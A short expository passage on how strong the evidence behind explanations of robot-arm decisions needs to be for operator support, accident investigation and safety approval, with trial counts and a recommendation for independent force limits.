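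Explanations meant to support operators should meet a higher standard, because an operator may have only seconds to decide whether to stop the arm. Researchers would need to test people beside the physical robot and include attempts in which the explanation is wrong. They should compare the explanation with a plain warning light, since the warning alone might account for the benefit. They should also test new scenes, because operators may have learned to rely on a pattern, such as short explanations before bad grasps, that could disappear when the robot moves to another table.

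Accident findings concern a single event, so a good average score isn't enough to support them. A method that is right in 80% of test cases may still be wrong about a particular accident, which may involve a fault the tests never included. Investigators should treat its explanation as a lead and check it by rerunning the recorded decision with the supposed cause removed. They should do the same for rival causes and, where it is safe, reconstruct the event with a physical robot.

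Safety approval needs the strongest evidence, because the explanation may affect many robots for years. If a group of robots fails 20 times a day and 5% of the explanations are wrong, operators will receive one wrong explanation a day on average. Passing a 59-trial test would still allow this. Showing an error rate below 1% takes 299 trials without a mistake, with a separate set for each type of robot or setting where the rate might differ. People independent of the manufacturer should choose the faults and score the results. Where a wrong explanation could lead to an injury, protection should come from a force limit or an emergency stop that works without the explanation.
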